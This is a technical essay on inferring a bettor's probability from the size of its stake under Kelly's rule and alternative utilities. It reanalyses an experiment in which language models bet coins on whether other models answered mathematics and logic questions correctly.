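A stake of 20% can come from a bettor who barely leans towards Yes or one who is nearly sure of it. Even across the range of risk aversion (γ) that Gjerstad cites as typical for people, 0.5 to 1.5, the same stake implies a probability of Yes anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65.

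A common shortcut on gambling websites is to divide the Kelly stake by γ, so that a bettor with γ = 2 would use half Kelly. *Optimal Betting* cites a theorem by the economist Robert Merton showing that a fixed multiple of Kelly is exactly right for such bettors if they can adjust their positions continuously. For a single bet on a yes-or-no event, Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, finds large and systematic departures from the shortcut. The table shows that it works only for small stakes. At a credence of 0.99, a bettor with γ = 2 stakes 82% of its bankroll, while a half-Kelly bettor stakes 49%. Large stakes can therefore rule out some staking rules. For example, a bettor who stakes more than half of its bankroll at even odds can't be using half Kelly.

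Under constant absolute risk aversion, a bettor feels the same about risking 200 coins whether it owns 1,000 or 10,000. Its utility is −exp(−aw), where a measures how strongly it dislikes risk. At even odds the best stake in coins, S, satisfies p exp(−aS) = (1 − p) exp(aS), so

S = log-odds of p / (2a).

This formula does not include the bankroll. With a = 0.001 and a credence of 0.6, the bettor stakes 203 coins however many it has. An observer who assumes Kelly's rule would infer from that stake a credence of 0.60 if the bankroll is 1,000 coins and 0.51 if it is 10,000. If the bankroll is 1,000 coins and the credence is above 0.88, the formula gives a stake larger than the bankroll.

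Breugem (2026) proves in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* that constant absolute risk aversion is the only smooth, risk-averse utility for which bet size is proportional to the gap in log-odds between credence and price. For such a bettor, doubling the stake corresponds to squaring the odds, so if 203 coins correspond to odds of 1.5 to 1, 406 coins correspond to 2.25 to 1.

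### The stake of a risk-neutral bettor

A risk-neutral bettor (γ = 0) cares only about the expected number of coins. At even odds, its expected gain rises with the stake whenever its credence is above 0.5, so it stakes as much as the rules allow, like Kelly's gambler with one dollar a week to bet. Its bet therefore shows which side of 0.5 its credence is on, but not how far from 0.5 it is. Gjerstad finds that bettors who enjoy risk behave the same way.

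Adding more bettors doesn't solve the problem. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, studies a market of risk-neutral traders who bet their whole budgets, which are unrelated to their beliefs. If the market settles at a price of 0.5, half of the traders have a credence above 0.5, but the average credence of all the traders could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Traders who defer to the price by averaging it with their own credence still bet their whole budgets, because the average stays on the same side of the price. Manski suggests that asking people for their probabilities directly may be better.

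A stake between zero and the maximum at least counts against risk neutrality. In Todasco's sample record, a model bet 14,800 coins when it could have bet 100,000. A bettor trying to maximise its expected coins would not choose that amount unless its credence was exactly 0.5 and it had no reason to prefer one stake over another.

### Losses, distorted probabilities and outside interests

A bettor may dislike losses more than any reasonable γ would explain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this loss aversion part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. Consider a bettor who follows Kelly's rule except that it gives losses L times their usual weight. It maximises p log(1 + f) + L(1 − p) log(1 − f), and its best stake satisfies

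p/(1 − p) = L × (1 + f)/(1 − f).

Loss aversion multiplies the odds implied by a stake by a constant, L, whereas risk aversion raises them to a power. If L is 2, a stake of 20% implies odds of 3 to 1, or a credence of 0.75, and the bettor stakes nothing until its credence passes two thirds. If it can back either side, a zero stake fits any credence between one third and two thirds, rather than only 0.5 as for a Kelly bettor.

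Kahneman and Tversky also proposed that people's decisions give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A simple version of this probability weighting halves the log-odds of every credence. A bettor with this weighting and logarithmic utility treats a credence of 0.69 as 0.60 and stakes 20% at even odds. An undistorted bettor with γ = 2 would stake the same amount, and the two agree at every credence when the price is 0.5. They differ only at other prices. Suppose both have a credence of 0.2 and Yes costs 20 cents. The γ = 2 bettor has no edge and doesn't bet, while the other treats 0.2 as 0.33 and buys.

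Money may also be worth more to a bettor if one outcome happens than if the other does. He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, consider a trader who will gain or lose some amount D from the event itself, apart from any bet. For log utility, a bankroll w and even odds, their formula reduces to a stake fraction of

f = (2p − 1) − (1 − p)D/w.

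A bettor with 1,000 coins and a credence of 0.6 who expects 500 more coins if the event happens should stake nothing on it, because a winning bet would add to its wealth only when it is already richer. If the event would instead cost it 500 coins, it should stake 400, which an observer would read as a credence of 0.70. Buying fire insurance is a bet of this second kind, and it doesn't show that the homeowner expects a fire. A model that earns points for right answers, in the same currency as its bets, is in the first bettor's position when it bets on its own answers.

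A difference in how much the bettor values coins after each outcome is even harder to detect. Suppose a football fan with log utility gives their team a 0.5 probability of winning, but would enjoy each unit of log wealth 1.5 times as much after a win. At even odds, this fan stakes 20% of their wealth on the team, exactly like a neutral bettor with a credence of 0.6. Changing the price doesn't distinguish the two bettors, because the fan's own odds of a win and the factor of 1.5 always appear multiplied together in the equation for the best stake.

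### Bets on a coin with known odds

When bettors know the probability, differences between their stakes should come from something other than belief. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that it would land heads 60% of the time. Players could bet any amount in their account on either side, at even odds. They would receive their final balance, up to a cap of $250 that the experimenters revealed only when a player came close to it. Most were economics or finance students, or young professionals at financial firms.

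Kelly's rule prescribes betting 20% of the balance on heads each time, or $5 on the first flip. The average bet was 15%, which under Kelly's rule implies a probability of 0.575, close to the true 0.6. But individual bets varied widely. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip, which Kelly's rule prescribes only when a win is certain. Others kept to small, constant bets, and quite a few thought it best to raise their stakes after losing. Of all the players, 28% went bust and only 21% reached the maximum payout. Haghani and Dewey calculate that about 95% would have reached it by betting a constant 10% to 20% on heads.

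Some of this spread has causes other than attitudes to risk. Only 75% of the players who answered a question about the coin said they believed it was biased as described. Two thirds bet on tails at least once. The 13 who did so most often were more likely to choose tails just after a run of heads, which suggests that they thought tails was due and that their credence for the next flip had moved away from the stated probability. The limit on winnings also gave players a reason to bet less as they approached it.

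If we know a player's credence, we can use the formulas for reading a stake to find the staking rule instead. A player who believed the stated 60% and always staked 15% on heads would have a γ of about 1.3, or be betting three quarters of Kelly. Haghani and Dewey think that most people are more risk-averse than a Kelly bettor, but that players should be less cautious than usual with $25 because it is a small part of what they own. Staking everything on heads fits a γ of zero or below. A player who raises the stake after each loss doesn't fit any fixed γ or λ, because the bet then depends on the last result as well as the credence and the bankroll.

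## How do the bankroll and the betting rules change the stake?

Even an observer who knows a bettor's attitude to risk may not know what the bettor counts as its bankroll. Suppose a model has 1,000 coins, 600 of them already in unsettled bets, and stakes another 100 at even odds. If it sized the bet against all 1,000 coins, Kelly's rule gives a credence of 0.55. If it counted only the 400 free coins, the rule gives 0.625.

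The blog Entropic Thoughts argues for counting total wealth, since how serious a loss is depends on how much money a person has at the time. Counting savings can make the balance of an experimental account almost irrelevant to the stake. For a log-utility player with $10,000 in savings and the $25 that Haghani and Dewey handed out, the Kelly stake on a coin with a 60% chance of heads is a fifth of the total, or about $2,005. On a single flip, this player should stake the whole $25 at any credence above roughly 0.501, but an observer who divides the stake by $25 would conclude that the player was certain. A language model has no savings, so the balance in its prompt is the natural denominator, but that balance changes as bets settle. A bet of 100,000 coins was 10% of the starting bankroll of Todasco's models and 1.5% of their average final bankroll of 6.7 million coins.

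Some betting rules, such as the budget splits in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, do not use a current bankroll. The size of a bet then shows how the forecaster rated that market against the others, and adding more markets can shrink the bet even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Kelly's rule avoids this problem, but many of the models using it in the same study lost everything, because one oversized bet on a misjudged edge could permanently empty the account.

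### Open bets and the next stake

In 2008 Thorp published a puzzle that the computer scientist Todd Proebsting had emailed him. A Kelly bettor with 1,000 coins gives an event a probability of 0.5. The bettor should stake 250 coins at odds of 2 to 1, or 400 coins at 5 to 1. But if the bettor stakes 250 coins at 2 to 1 and the odds then improve to 5 to 1, the bettor should add another 225 under Kelly's rule. The total is then 475 coins, more than the 400 the bettor would have staked if the odds had been 5 to 1 from the start.

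Zambrano (2014), in *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty*, explains the result by revaluing the first bet, which will pay 750 coins if the event happens. At the new odds of 5 to 1, a bet that pays 750 coins costs 125, so the first bet is now worth 125. With 750 coins in cash, the bettor has 875 in all. The Kelly stake at these odds is 40% of 875, or 350. The first bet counts for 125 of that, so the bettor stakes another 225.

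An observer who doesn't know about the first bet will misread the second. The stake of 225 implies a credence of 0.35 if the observer divides it by the original 1,000 coins, and 0.42 if they divide it by the 750 in cash. Adding up both stakes and treating them as one bet at 5 to 1 implies 0.56. To recover 0.5, the observer has to add the ticket's current value to the new stake and divide by the bettor's current wealth, which gives 350/875. Zambrano proves that the same overshoot happens with any smooth risk-averse utility, and shows that it also happens with fractional Kelly, so assuming a more cautious bettor does not remove the problem.

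An earlier bet on the same question changes what a new stake implies about the bettor's credence. A bettor with a credence of 0.6 that has staked 200 of its 1,000 coins at even odds should add nothing if it gets the same offer again. On a new question at even odds, staking nothing would imply a credence of 0.5. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) handles the general case by treating the odds as an exchange rate between what the bettor will own under one outcome and what it will own under another. A new bet then measures the difference between the holdings the bettor wants and those it already has.

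The best stake also depends on bets the bettor expects to make later. If Proebsting's bettor knows from the start that there is a 50% chance of a later offer at 5 to 1, the best stake at 2 to 1 is zero, even though a credence of 0.5 is well above the price of one third.

### Two bets at once

Bets that settle together interfere with each other even when the events are unrelated. Suppose a log-utility bettor has credence p in each of two independent answers and stakes a fraction f on each at even odds. With probability p² it wins both bets and its bankroll grows by 2f. With probability (1 − p)² it loses both and the bankroll shrinks by 2f. Otherwise the win and the loss cancel. Since a split result changes nothing, the bettor is in effect making one bet of size 2f, with a chance of winning equal to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). Applying Kelly's rule to that bet and halving the answer gives the formula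 in Thorp:

f = (p² − (1 − p)²) / (2(p² + (1 − p)²)).

When a model with a credence of 0.9 in each of two answers bets on both at once, it stakes 49% of the bankroll on each, compared with 80% for a single bet. Applying the one-bet formula to the 49% stake gives a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.9. At a credence of 0.6, the stake falls only from 20% to 19.2%. Long (2026), in *Optimal Parlay Wagering and Whitrow Asymptotics*, proves that for small edges the difference between the two stakes shrinks with the cube of the edge, so halving both edges cuts it to about an eighth. Thorp placed five to fifteen sports bets a day, with a typical edge of 6%, and needed to reduce his stakes only moderately.

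When the two credences differ, the weaker bet loses most. A bettor with credences of 0.9 and 0.6 should stake 79% on the first answer and 7% on the second. The one-bet formula reads these as 0.89 and 0.54. An observer who sees both stakes, f₁ and f₂, can undo the damage, because Thorp's equations for this case rearrange to

(odds on answer 1)² = (1 + f₁ + f₂)/(1 − f₁ − f₂) × (1 + f₁ − f₂)/(1 − f₁ + f₂).

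The correction is sensitive to rounding at high credences. A bettor with 1,000 coins should stake 488 on each of two bets if both credences are 0.90, and 497 on each if both are 0.95. A bettor who rounds to the nearest 50 would stake 500 on each bet in both cases.

The stake also depends on which other bets are available. Suppose the bettor can also buy a parlay, which pays only if both answers are right, at odds of 3 to 1. If the bettor has a credence of 0.9 in each answer and follows Long's formula, they put 64% of the bankroll on the parlay and 16% on each single answer. A reader who saw only one of the single bets would infer a credence of 0.58. Grant, Johnstone and Kwon (2008), in *Optimal Betting Strategies for Simultaneous Games*, find that the best mix of singles and parlays at such multiplied odds depends on the bettor's utility function.

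Correlation between bets can change the stake more than any of this. Thorp works out the best stakes for two even-odds bets, each with a credence of 0.6. If the bets always win or lose together, they amount to one bet, and the best stake is 10% of the bankroll on each. If they are independent it is 19.2%, and if they can never both lose it is 50%. Applied to these stakes, the one-bet formula gives credences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75, although the actual credence is 0.6 in every case. In Todasco's experiment, several of the six answering models may well have failed on the same hard questions. If the six always succeeded or failed together, a Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.9 and no cap on its bets should split its 80% stake evenly among them. Each bet would then be 13% of the bankroll, which the formula would convert to a credence of 0.57.

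### Many bets and a scarce bankroll

*Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang, 2008) extends the problem to any number of equal, independent bets at even odds. With M bets, each stake has to stay below 1/M of the bankroll, or losing all M would leave nothing. Solving the paper's equation numerically gives the best stake on each bet.

| Credence | One bet | Two bets | Five bets | Ten bets |
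|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 19.2% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With ten bets, a bettor puts almost exactly a tenth of the bankroll on each, whether it gives every answer a probability of 0.60 or 0.90. The one-bet formula gives a probability of 0.55 in both cases.

When the credences differ, a shortage of coins squeezes out the weaker bets. Let eᵢ be the edge on bet i, vᵢ the variance of its gain per coin staked, and B the largest share of the bankroll that the bettor can put down in total. For small stakes on independent bets, expected log growth is roughly the sum of

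eᵢfᵢ − vᵢfᵢ²/2

over all the bets. The first coin on bet i adds growth at the rate eᵢ. Later coins add less, and at a stake of fᵢ the rate has fallen to eᵢ − vᵢfᵢ. A bettor with plenty of coins raises every stake until this rate reaches zero. If the coins run out first, the bettor gains by moving them from bets with a low rate to bets with a higher one, and stops when all the active bets share a common rate τ. Setting eᵢ − vᵢfᵢ equal to τ gives

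fᵢ = (eᵢ − τ)/vᵢ

for every bet with an edge above τ, and zero for the rest. The requirement that the stakes add up to B fixes the threshold τ, which rises as more good bets compete for the same coins. Laureti, Medo and Zhang (2007), in *Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios*, derive a rule of this form for investments. They use the word "condensation" for what happens when an investor who cannot borrow drops profitable assets altogether.

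Suppose a bettor has 1,000 coins, may stake at most 240 of them, and has credences of 0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60 in five answers. The variance is close to 1 because the odds are even and the edges are small. The separate Kelly stakes would be 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 coins, which add up to 600. Subtracting a threshold of 0.08 from each edge reduces the total to 240, with nothing on the first two answers and 40, 80 and 120 coins on the others. Inferring credences from these three stakes with Kelly's rule gives 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, each 0.04 too low.

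The stakes still rank the credences correctly, except that the two weakest answers now tie at zero, but they no longer give the right values. The three positive stakes don't reveal the error, because a bettor with ample coins and credences of 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 would place the same bets. An observer who knew the threshold could correct each reading by adding half the threshold to it. One bet on an event with a known probability would be enough to find the threshold, and if the bettor left part of its allowance unspent, the threshold was probably zero. When prices differ, the stakes can rank the credences wrongly, whether or not coins are short. For example, a Kelly bettor stakes 38% on an answer it rates at 0.50 when the price is 0.20, but only 33% on one it rates at 0.90 when the price is 0.85.

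The threshold formula is an approximation, and *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) gives examples of how such approximations can fail. For one even-odds bet at a credence of 0.9, dividing edge by variance gives 0.8/0.36, a stake of more than twice the bankroll. Finding the exact stakes for many unequal bets generally requires a computer. The obvious method checks every combination of wins and losses, which means more than a million combinations for 20 bets, though *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (Tepelyan and Lam, 2026) gives a shortcut that handles hundreds of independent bets. A language model that writes its stakes directly in its answer has presumably done no such calculation, so an observer who inverts the exact solution may be correcting for an adjustment that the model never made.

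### Caps, minimums and whole coins

A bettor facing a cap should stake the Kelly amount or the cap, whichever is smaller. With a cap of 10%, Todasco's initial limit, every credence from 0.55 to 1 produces the same bet at even odds. More cautious bettors reveal more about their credences under the same cap, because a half-Kelly bettor doesn't reach it until a credence of 0.60 and a quarter-Kelly bettor until 0.70.

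A model might also scale its bets to the cap, saving the largest for answers it is sure of. If its stake is the edge multiplied by the cap, it is using one-tenth Kelly, and a bet of half the maximum means a credence of 0.75. Under full Kelly, the same bet means a credence of 0.525. Bets that cluster near the limit are hard to interpret under either rule. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models bet on the tournament's 104 matches, and Gemini staked an average of $84 of a $100 budget.

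Some caps on the stake come from outside the betting rules. Grady and colleagues describe how the professional gambler Bill Benter kept his stakes below the Kelly amount, partly because his own bets moved the market.

A minimum stake makes credences near 0.5 hard to tell apart. If a bettor must stake at least 5% on one side or the other, every credence between 0.475 and 0.525 produces a 5% bet. If it can also pass, a Kelly bettor should bet the minimum once its edge exceeds about half that minimum, because a stake of up to twice the Kelly amount still adds growth. A 5% bet is then consistent with a credence of about 0.512 to 0.525 in the chosen side, and a pass with any credence closer to 0.5.

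Blackjack players often make small "waiting" bets on hands they expect to lose, to keep their place for the good ones. In Thorp's example, half the hands give the player a 49% chance of winning and the other half give a 51% chance. A waiting bet of fixed size leaves the best stake on the good hands at 2% of the bankroll. But if the waiting bet has to be a third of the large bet, the best large bet falls to 1.2%, because raising it also raises the losses on the bad hands.

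Whole-number stakes limit the precision of any reading. At even odds, a one-coin change in the stake shifts the reading by 0.0005 if the bettor has 1,000 coins, which hardly matters. With 10 coins, it shifts the reading by 0.05, so the only possible readings are 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 1. A bettor that tends to choose round numbers loses precision in the same way, however many coins it has.

### Playing for a target or a prize

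The instruction to finish with as many coins as possible can mean several things. A bettor that takes it to mean maximizing its expected balance is risk neutral, and Medo and colleagues show that it should stake everything on every favourable bet, however many rounds there are. Other goals make the stake depend on the balance itself. Suppose a bettor has 1,000 coins, needs 1,200 and has one even-odds bet left. If only reaching the target matters, a stake of 200 coins, which is just enough, is the right bet whether the bettor's credence is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1.

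When the odds are unfavourable and there is no deadline, the best way to reach a target is bold play, which means staking everything or just enough to get there, whichever is less. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved this in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). A bold player with 200 coins who needs 1,000 stakes 200, then 400 if the first bet wins, then 200 of the resulting 800. Under Kelly's rule, those bets imply credences of 1, 1 and 0.625, although the player thinks each bet is more likely to lose than to win.

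A deadline can force someone with favourable odds to bet the same way. In Thorp's extreme example, a player who must turn 1 coin into 1,024 in ten even-money bets can succeed only by staking everything each time. Small changes in the target can also change the pattern of bets abruptly. *Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets* (2020) considers a gambler who can split a sum among several independent bets and needs a given share of it to be on winning bets. If each bet's chance of winning and the required share are both two thirds, three equal bets are best and succeed 74% of the time. If both are three quarters, the gambler should put everything on a single bet.

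Competition between bettors also distorts stakes. Thorp points out that after one favourable bet, anyone who staked more than the Kelly amount is ahead of the Kelly bettor if the bet won, which has probability p. After two bets, they are ahead only if both won. That is more likely than not when p is above 0.71, and at lower values a player who stakes less than Kelly has the better chance of being ahead. A model competing for first place on a leaderboard could therefore have good reason to bet more or less than the Kelly amount, even if its probability estimates stay the same.

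### Watson's wagers

IBM's question-answering computer Watson had to decide how much to bet when it beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A few clues in each game are Daily Doubles, which only one player answers, after choosing a wager. A right answer adds the wager to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so these are even-odds bets. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes how Watson chose its wagers.

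Watson first estimated its chance p of answering correctly from its record on earlier clues in the same category. A neural network, trained on millions of simulated games, estimated the probability V of winning the whole game from any set of scores. For each legal bet from a score of S, Watson then computed

p × V(S + bet) + (1 − p) × V(S − bet)

and looked for the highest value. V takes the place of the logarithm in Kelly's rule. The important difference is that V depends on the opponents' scores and on how much of the game remains.

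In one practice game, Watson had $11,000, its two opponents had $4,200 each, and its estimated chance of answering correctly was 75%. The best bet was about $9,300. It would have been $5, the minimum, at 45% and the entire $11,000 at 85%. Watson's stake rose with its confidence, as it would under Kelly's rule, but much more steeply. Under Kelly's rule, the bet at 75% would have been $5,500, and a $9,300 bet would imply a 92% chance of answering correctly.

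Watson actually bet $6,700. The team found the pure calculation frighteningly risky, so they added a penalty for volatility and a limit on how far a wrong answer could reduce the chance of winning. In this case, the smaller bet lowered Watson's chance of winning the game by only 0.2 percentage points. Under Kelly's rule, a $6,700 bet implies a probability of 0.80, which is closer to the true 0.75 only because the programmers' caution happened to partly offset the score's effect on the bet.

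Near the end of a game, the scores mattered even more. With four ordinary clues left, Watson had $19,800 against $14,300 and $13,000, and an estimated 71.8% chance of answering correctly. Its chance of winning the game peaked at a bet of about $3,000, which protected its lead, and again at about $12,000, where a right answer would put it out of reach. Under Kelly's rule, those bets would imply probabilities of 0.58 and 0.80. On the final clue, where all the players bet at once, a leader normally bets just enough to stay ahead if the runner-up doubles their score. That amount depends on the two scores, not on how well the leader knows the subject.

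Tesauro and colleagues also measured how much each component improved the win rate. An older set of rules based only on the scores won 61% of simulated games. The neural network with a fixed, average confidence won 64%, and replacing that average with Watson's live confidence on each clue raised the win rate to 67%.

Tesauro and colleagues could not do the same for human contestants, because the records do not show how confident they were. They assumed that contestants had the average success rate for a clue's row on the board, between about 57% and 72%, rather than inferring their confidence from the wagers. They then calculated what someone with that chance should have bet on the last Daily Double. The recommended wager averaged $6,220, while the contestants had bet an average of $2,870. Because they knew the contestants' success rate, they could attribute the small bets to excessive caution.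 An observer with only the wagers and Kelly's rule would have concluded that the contestants doubted they would answer correctly.

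## What happened when language models bet at even odds?

Watson's programmers wrote its staking rule, so they could explain its wagers. Todasco's 2025 experiment gave language models a bankroll, even odds and a goal, but let them decide how much to stake. Versions of Grok, Mistral and Qwen forecast whether six other models had answered 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The answer was a number for 66 of the questions, such as the least common multiple of 428 and 1,102, and yes or no for the other 34, such as whether 67,273,901 is prime.

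Each bettor went through the whole set three times with bets and three times without, which gave nine runs and 5,400 forecasts in each condition. The questions came in four rounds of 25, so a bettor judging six models placed 150 bets a round. It had to stake between 1 and 100,000 coins on every forecast, and its total stakes in a round could not exceed its current bankroll, which began at 1,000,000 coins. After each of the first three rounds, it was told which answers had been right and how many coins it had. The prompt didn't name the answering models but described each one, for example as a model with 2 billion parameters, suited to lightweight tasks.

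Todasco ran the models by hand through their websites and calls the study a pilot. In three of the betting runs, the stakes in a round exceeded the bankroll by about 0.2%, although the bettor tracked its wins and losses correctly. Todasco concludes that software, rather than the model, should enforce limits such as the bankroll.

### Did betting improve the forecasts?

Forecasts with bets were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% without. A gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if betting made no difference (p = .089). Accuracy also improved faster with bets, and this result was clearer. Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points with bets and by 2.9 points without (p = .011).

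| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With bets | 75.3% | 79.1% | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| Without bets | 79.4% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 82.3% |

Almost half of the betting runs' extra improvement comes from starting lower. They were 4.1 points behind in round 1, before any feedback, and 4.9 points ahead in round 4.

The bettors mostly had to learn which models were weak. DeepSeek R1 answered 97 of the 100 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R2 answered 95 each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90. Claude 3 Haiku answered 38 and Gemma 2 2B answered 22. Someone who always backed the first four models and bet against the last two would have been right 86.2% of the time without reading the questions. None of the 18 runs did that well. This rule relies on hindsight, but a bettor could have learned most of it from one round of results.

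The betting runs moved closer to this rule. They forecast a right answer from Gemma or Haiku about 31% of the time, compared with 48% in the runs without bets. In one of its betting runs, Mistral bet against Gemma and Haiku on all 100 questions and for Sonnet and the two DeepSeek models on all 100. So for five of the six models, its choice of side did not depend on the question.

The small overall gain in accuracy also depends heavily on one run without bets, in which Mistral forecast that DeepSeek R1 would be right only 37% of the time. That misjudgement lowered the run's accuracy by about 10 points and the average for its condition by about 1.1 points, nearly half of the gap between the two conditions. The prompts also gave the model different roles. Without bets, it was to act as a "careful forecaster", and with them as an expert gambler hoping to earn a lot of coins. Even a reliable difference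 in accuracy could therefore have come from the role instead of the bets.

### Turning the stakes into probabilities

Todasco emphasizes the stakes more than the accuracy. Bets of under 1,000 coins won 73.9% of the time, bets in the next two bands won 76.0% and 89.1%, and bets of 40,000 or more won 98.8%. For these rates to average 81.5%, at least half of the bets must have been in the two lower bands and no more than about 31% in the top one.

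Kelly's rule at even odds turns the same stakes into probabilities that are far too low. The table uses the starting bankroll and the average bankroll at the start of round 4, about 4.3 million coins.

| Stake in coins | Bets won | Implied probability with 1 million coins | Implied probability with 4.3 million coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 73.9% | at most 0.5005 | at most 0.5001 |
| 40,000 to 100,000 | 98.8% | 0.52 to 0.55 | 0.505 to 0.512 |

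No bettor could have avoided this. In round 1, 150 bets share 1,000,000 coins, so the average stake cannot exceed 6,667 coins, which implies a probability of 0.503. The largest stake the rules allow, 100,000 coins, implies 0.55. A Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.815 in a single forecast would stake 63% of its bankroll, and doing so on all 150 bets would take more than 94 bankrolls. Winning makes the reading worse, because bankrolls grow while the cap stays the same. By round 4 the bettors were right 87% of the time, but the cap was only 2.3% of the average bankroll, so a bettor with that bankroll could not have signalled more than 0.512, even if it was certain of an answer.

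The meaning of a bet's size depends on the bettor's staking rule. In round 1, a risk-neutral bettor would put about 100,000 coins on each of its ten surest forecasts and a single coin on each of the rest. A bet of 100,000 would then show that the forecast was among the bettor's ten surest, but its credence could be 0.70 in a hard round or 0.999 in an easy one.

### Why did the larger bets win more often?

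Larger bets still won more often across the four bands, whatever rule produced them. But the bands combine all four rounds and all six answering models, and either kind of pooling can create a link between stake and accuracy that is unrelated to how sure the bettor was about a particular answer.

The bankrolls grew while the forecasts improved. Suppose a bettor splits all its coins equally among the 150 bets in every round. With Todasco's average bankrolls, it would stake 6,667 coins on each forecast in round 1, when 75% of the forecasts were right, and about 28,700 in round 4, when 87% were. Its stakes are equal within each round, so they can't distinguish safer forecasts from riskier ones. But if the rounds were pooled, its larger bets would win more often, and its stakes would have an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for chance.

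If the bettors used large bets freely, most of those bets also had to come from later rounds. A bankroll of 1,000,000 coins covers at most 25 bets of 40,000, while 4.3 million covers 107. But growth in the bankroll can explain only part of the pattern. Accuracy differs by 25 points between the bottom and top bands, but by only 12 between rounds. The top band was also right 98.8% of the time, while no run was right more than 89.3% of the time in any round.

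The most likely candidate is the identity of the answering model. A hypothetical bettor could always back the four strong models, always bet against the two weak ones, and use only three sizes of stake. It would place its largest bets whenever Gemini or either DeepSeek model has to give a number, its smallest on everything Haiku answers and on Gemma's yes-or-no questions, and medium bets on the rest. Its large bets would win 99% of the time, its medium bets 90% and its small bets 60%, based on the success rates Todasco reports for each model and type of question. Its AUROC would be 0.80.

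This imaginary bettor reproduces the two upper bands almost exactly without considering whether 67,273,901 looks hard to factor. Its small bets do worse than the real ones, presumably because the real bettors also bet small amounts on many answers by strong models, especially in round 1. The rule was chosen to fit the results, so it does not prove that the real bettors worked this way, but it shows that they could have produced Todasco's main finding with a rough idea of six models and two kinds of question.

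That would still be knowledge, and a model's track record is a good basis for a credence. But if the stakes mostly reflect that DeepSeek is good and Gemma is bad, a user could get the same information from a list of the six models' average scores. A user who wants to know which of DeepSeek's answers to check needs stakes that vary with how likely each answer is to be correct.

Other researchers have run into the same issue with other measures of confidence. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined claims that a language model's internal activity early in its reasoning shows whether it will reach the right answer. Those claims rested on AUROCs computed across many problems. Bulut closely reconstructed one of them and, pooling all the problems, got an AUROC of 0.849 from the first four tokens. Comparing only different attempts at the same problem gave 0.496, no better than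 chance, which showed that the signal reflected which problems were easy.

Bulut gives a formula that separates the two sources. Sort the forecasts into groups, pair every right forecast with every wrong one, and let s be the share of pairs whose members come from the same group. Then

pooled AUROC = s × AUROC within groups + (1 − s) × AUROC between groups.

A stake that depends only on the group is constant within it, so its AUROC within groups is exactly 0.5, whatever its pooled AUROC. For the imaginary bettor, with one group for each answering model and type of question, the share of pairs that fall within a group, s, is only about 0.07. The other 93% compare different models or different types of question. The pooled AUROC therefore hardly depends on how well the stakes tell apart one model's answers to similar questions.

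*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) leaves pooled AUROCs out of its main results for this reason, and warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods. A pooled comparison of Todasco's bettors might therefore rank Grok's stakes above Qwen's even if Qwen's were better for every answering model.

The stakes seem to have depended on more than the model's identity. Bets in the top band won 98.8% of the time, more than the 97% that DeepSeek R1, the best of the six models, achieved overall. Choosing the right models could not by itself have produced that rate, so the bettors must also have picked favourable questions or rounds. Preferring questions with numerical answers would have been enough, since DeepSeek R1 got all 66 of those right.

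### What did the stake sizes earn?

*JockeyBench* (2026), which has models bet on horse races, replayed 425 bets with equal stakes to check whether their sizes mattered. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had originally sized the bets by Kelly's rule. They lost 56.2% of the money staked at their original sizes and 55.1% at 100 yen each, so the model lost money because it chose bad bets, and the sizes barely mattered.

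This check can be done roughly for Todasco's runs, because each run's accuracy in each round is known. If every run had made the same forecasts but split its entire bankroll equally over its 150 bets, the average bankroll would have reached 4.0 million coins by the start of round 4 and 7.0 million at the end. The actual averages were about 4.3 million and 6.7 million, so choosing their own bet sizes left the bettors slightly ahead after three rounds and slightly behind after four.

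The weak finish doesn't contradict the 98.8%. Unstaked coins earn nothing, so a bettor that sizes its bets well but holds back part of its bankroll can end up with less than one that spreads everything evenly. Since the larger bets won more often, unstaked coins are the most likely reason for the weak finish. The totals do show that the growth in the bankrolls isn't evidence of skilful staking, because being right four times out of five at even odds is enough to produce it.

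### Was one of the bettors "Kelly-style"?

Todasco describes one model's betting as "Kelly-style", which at even odds should mean that it stakes a fraction of its bankroll proportional to its edge, 2p − 1. If a bettor's credences matched the win rates of the bottom and top bands, 0.739 and 0.988, its edges would be 0.478 and 0.976. Betting any constant fraction of the Kelly stake, it would then stake about twice as much on a forecast in the top band as on one in the bottom band. But the smallest bet in Todasco's top band is at least 40 times as large as any bet in the bottom one. Growth in the average bankroll up to round 4 can raise the expected ratio from two to only about nine.

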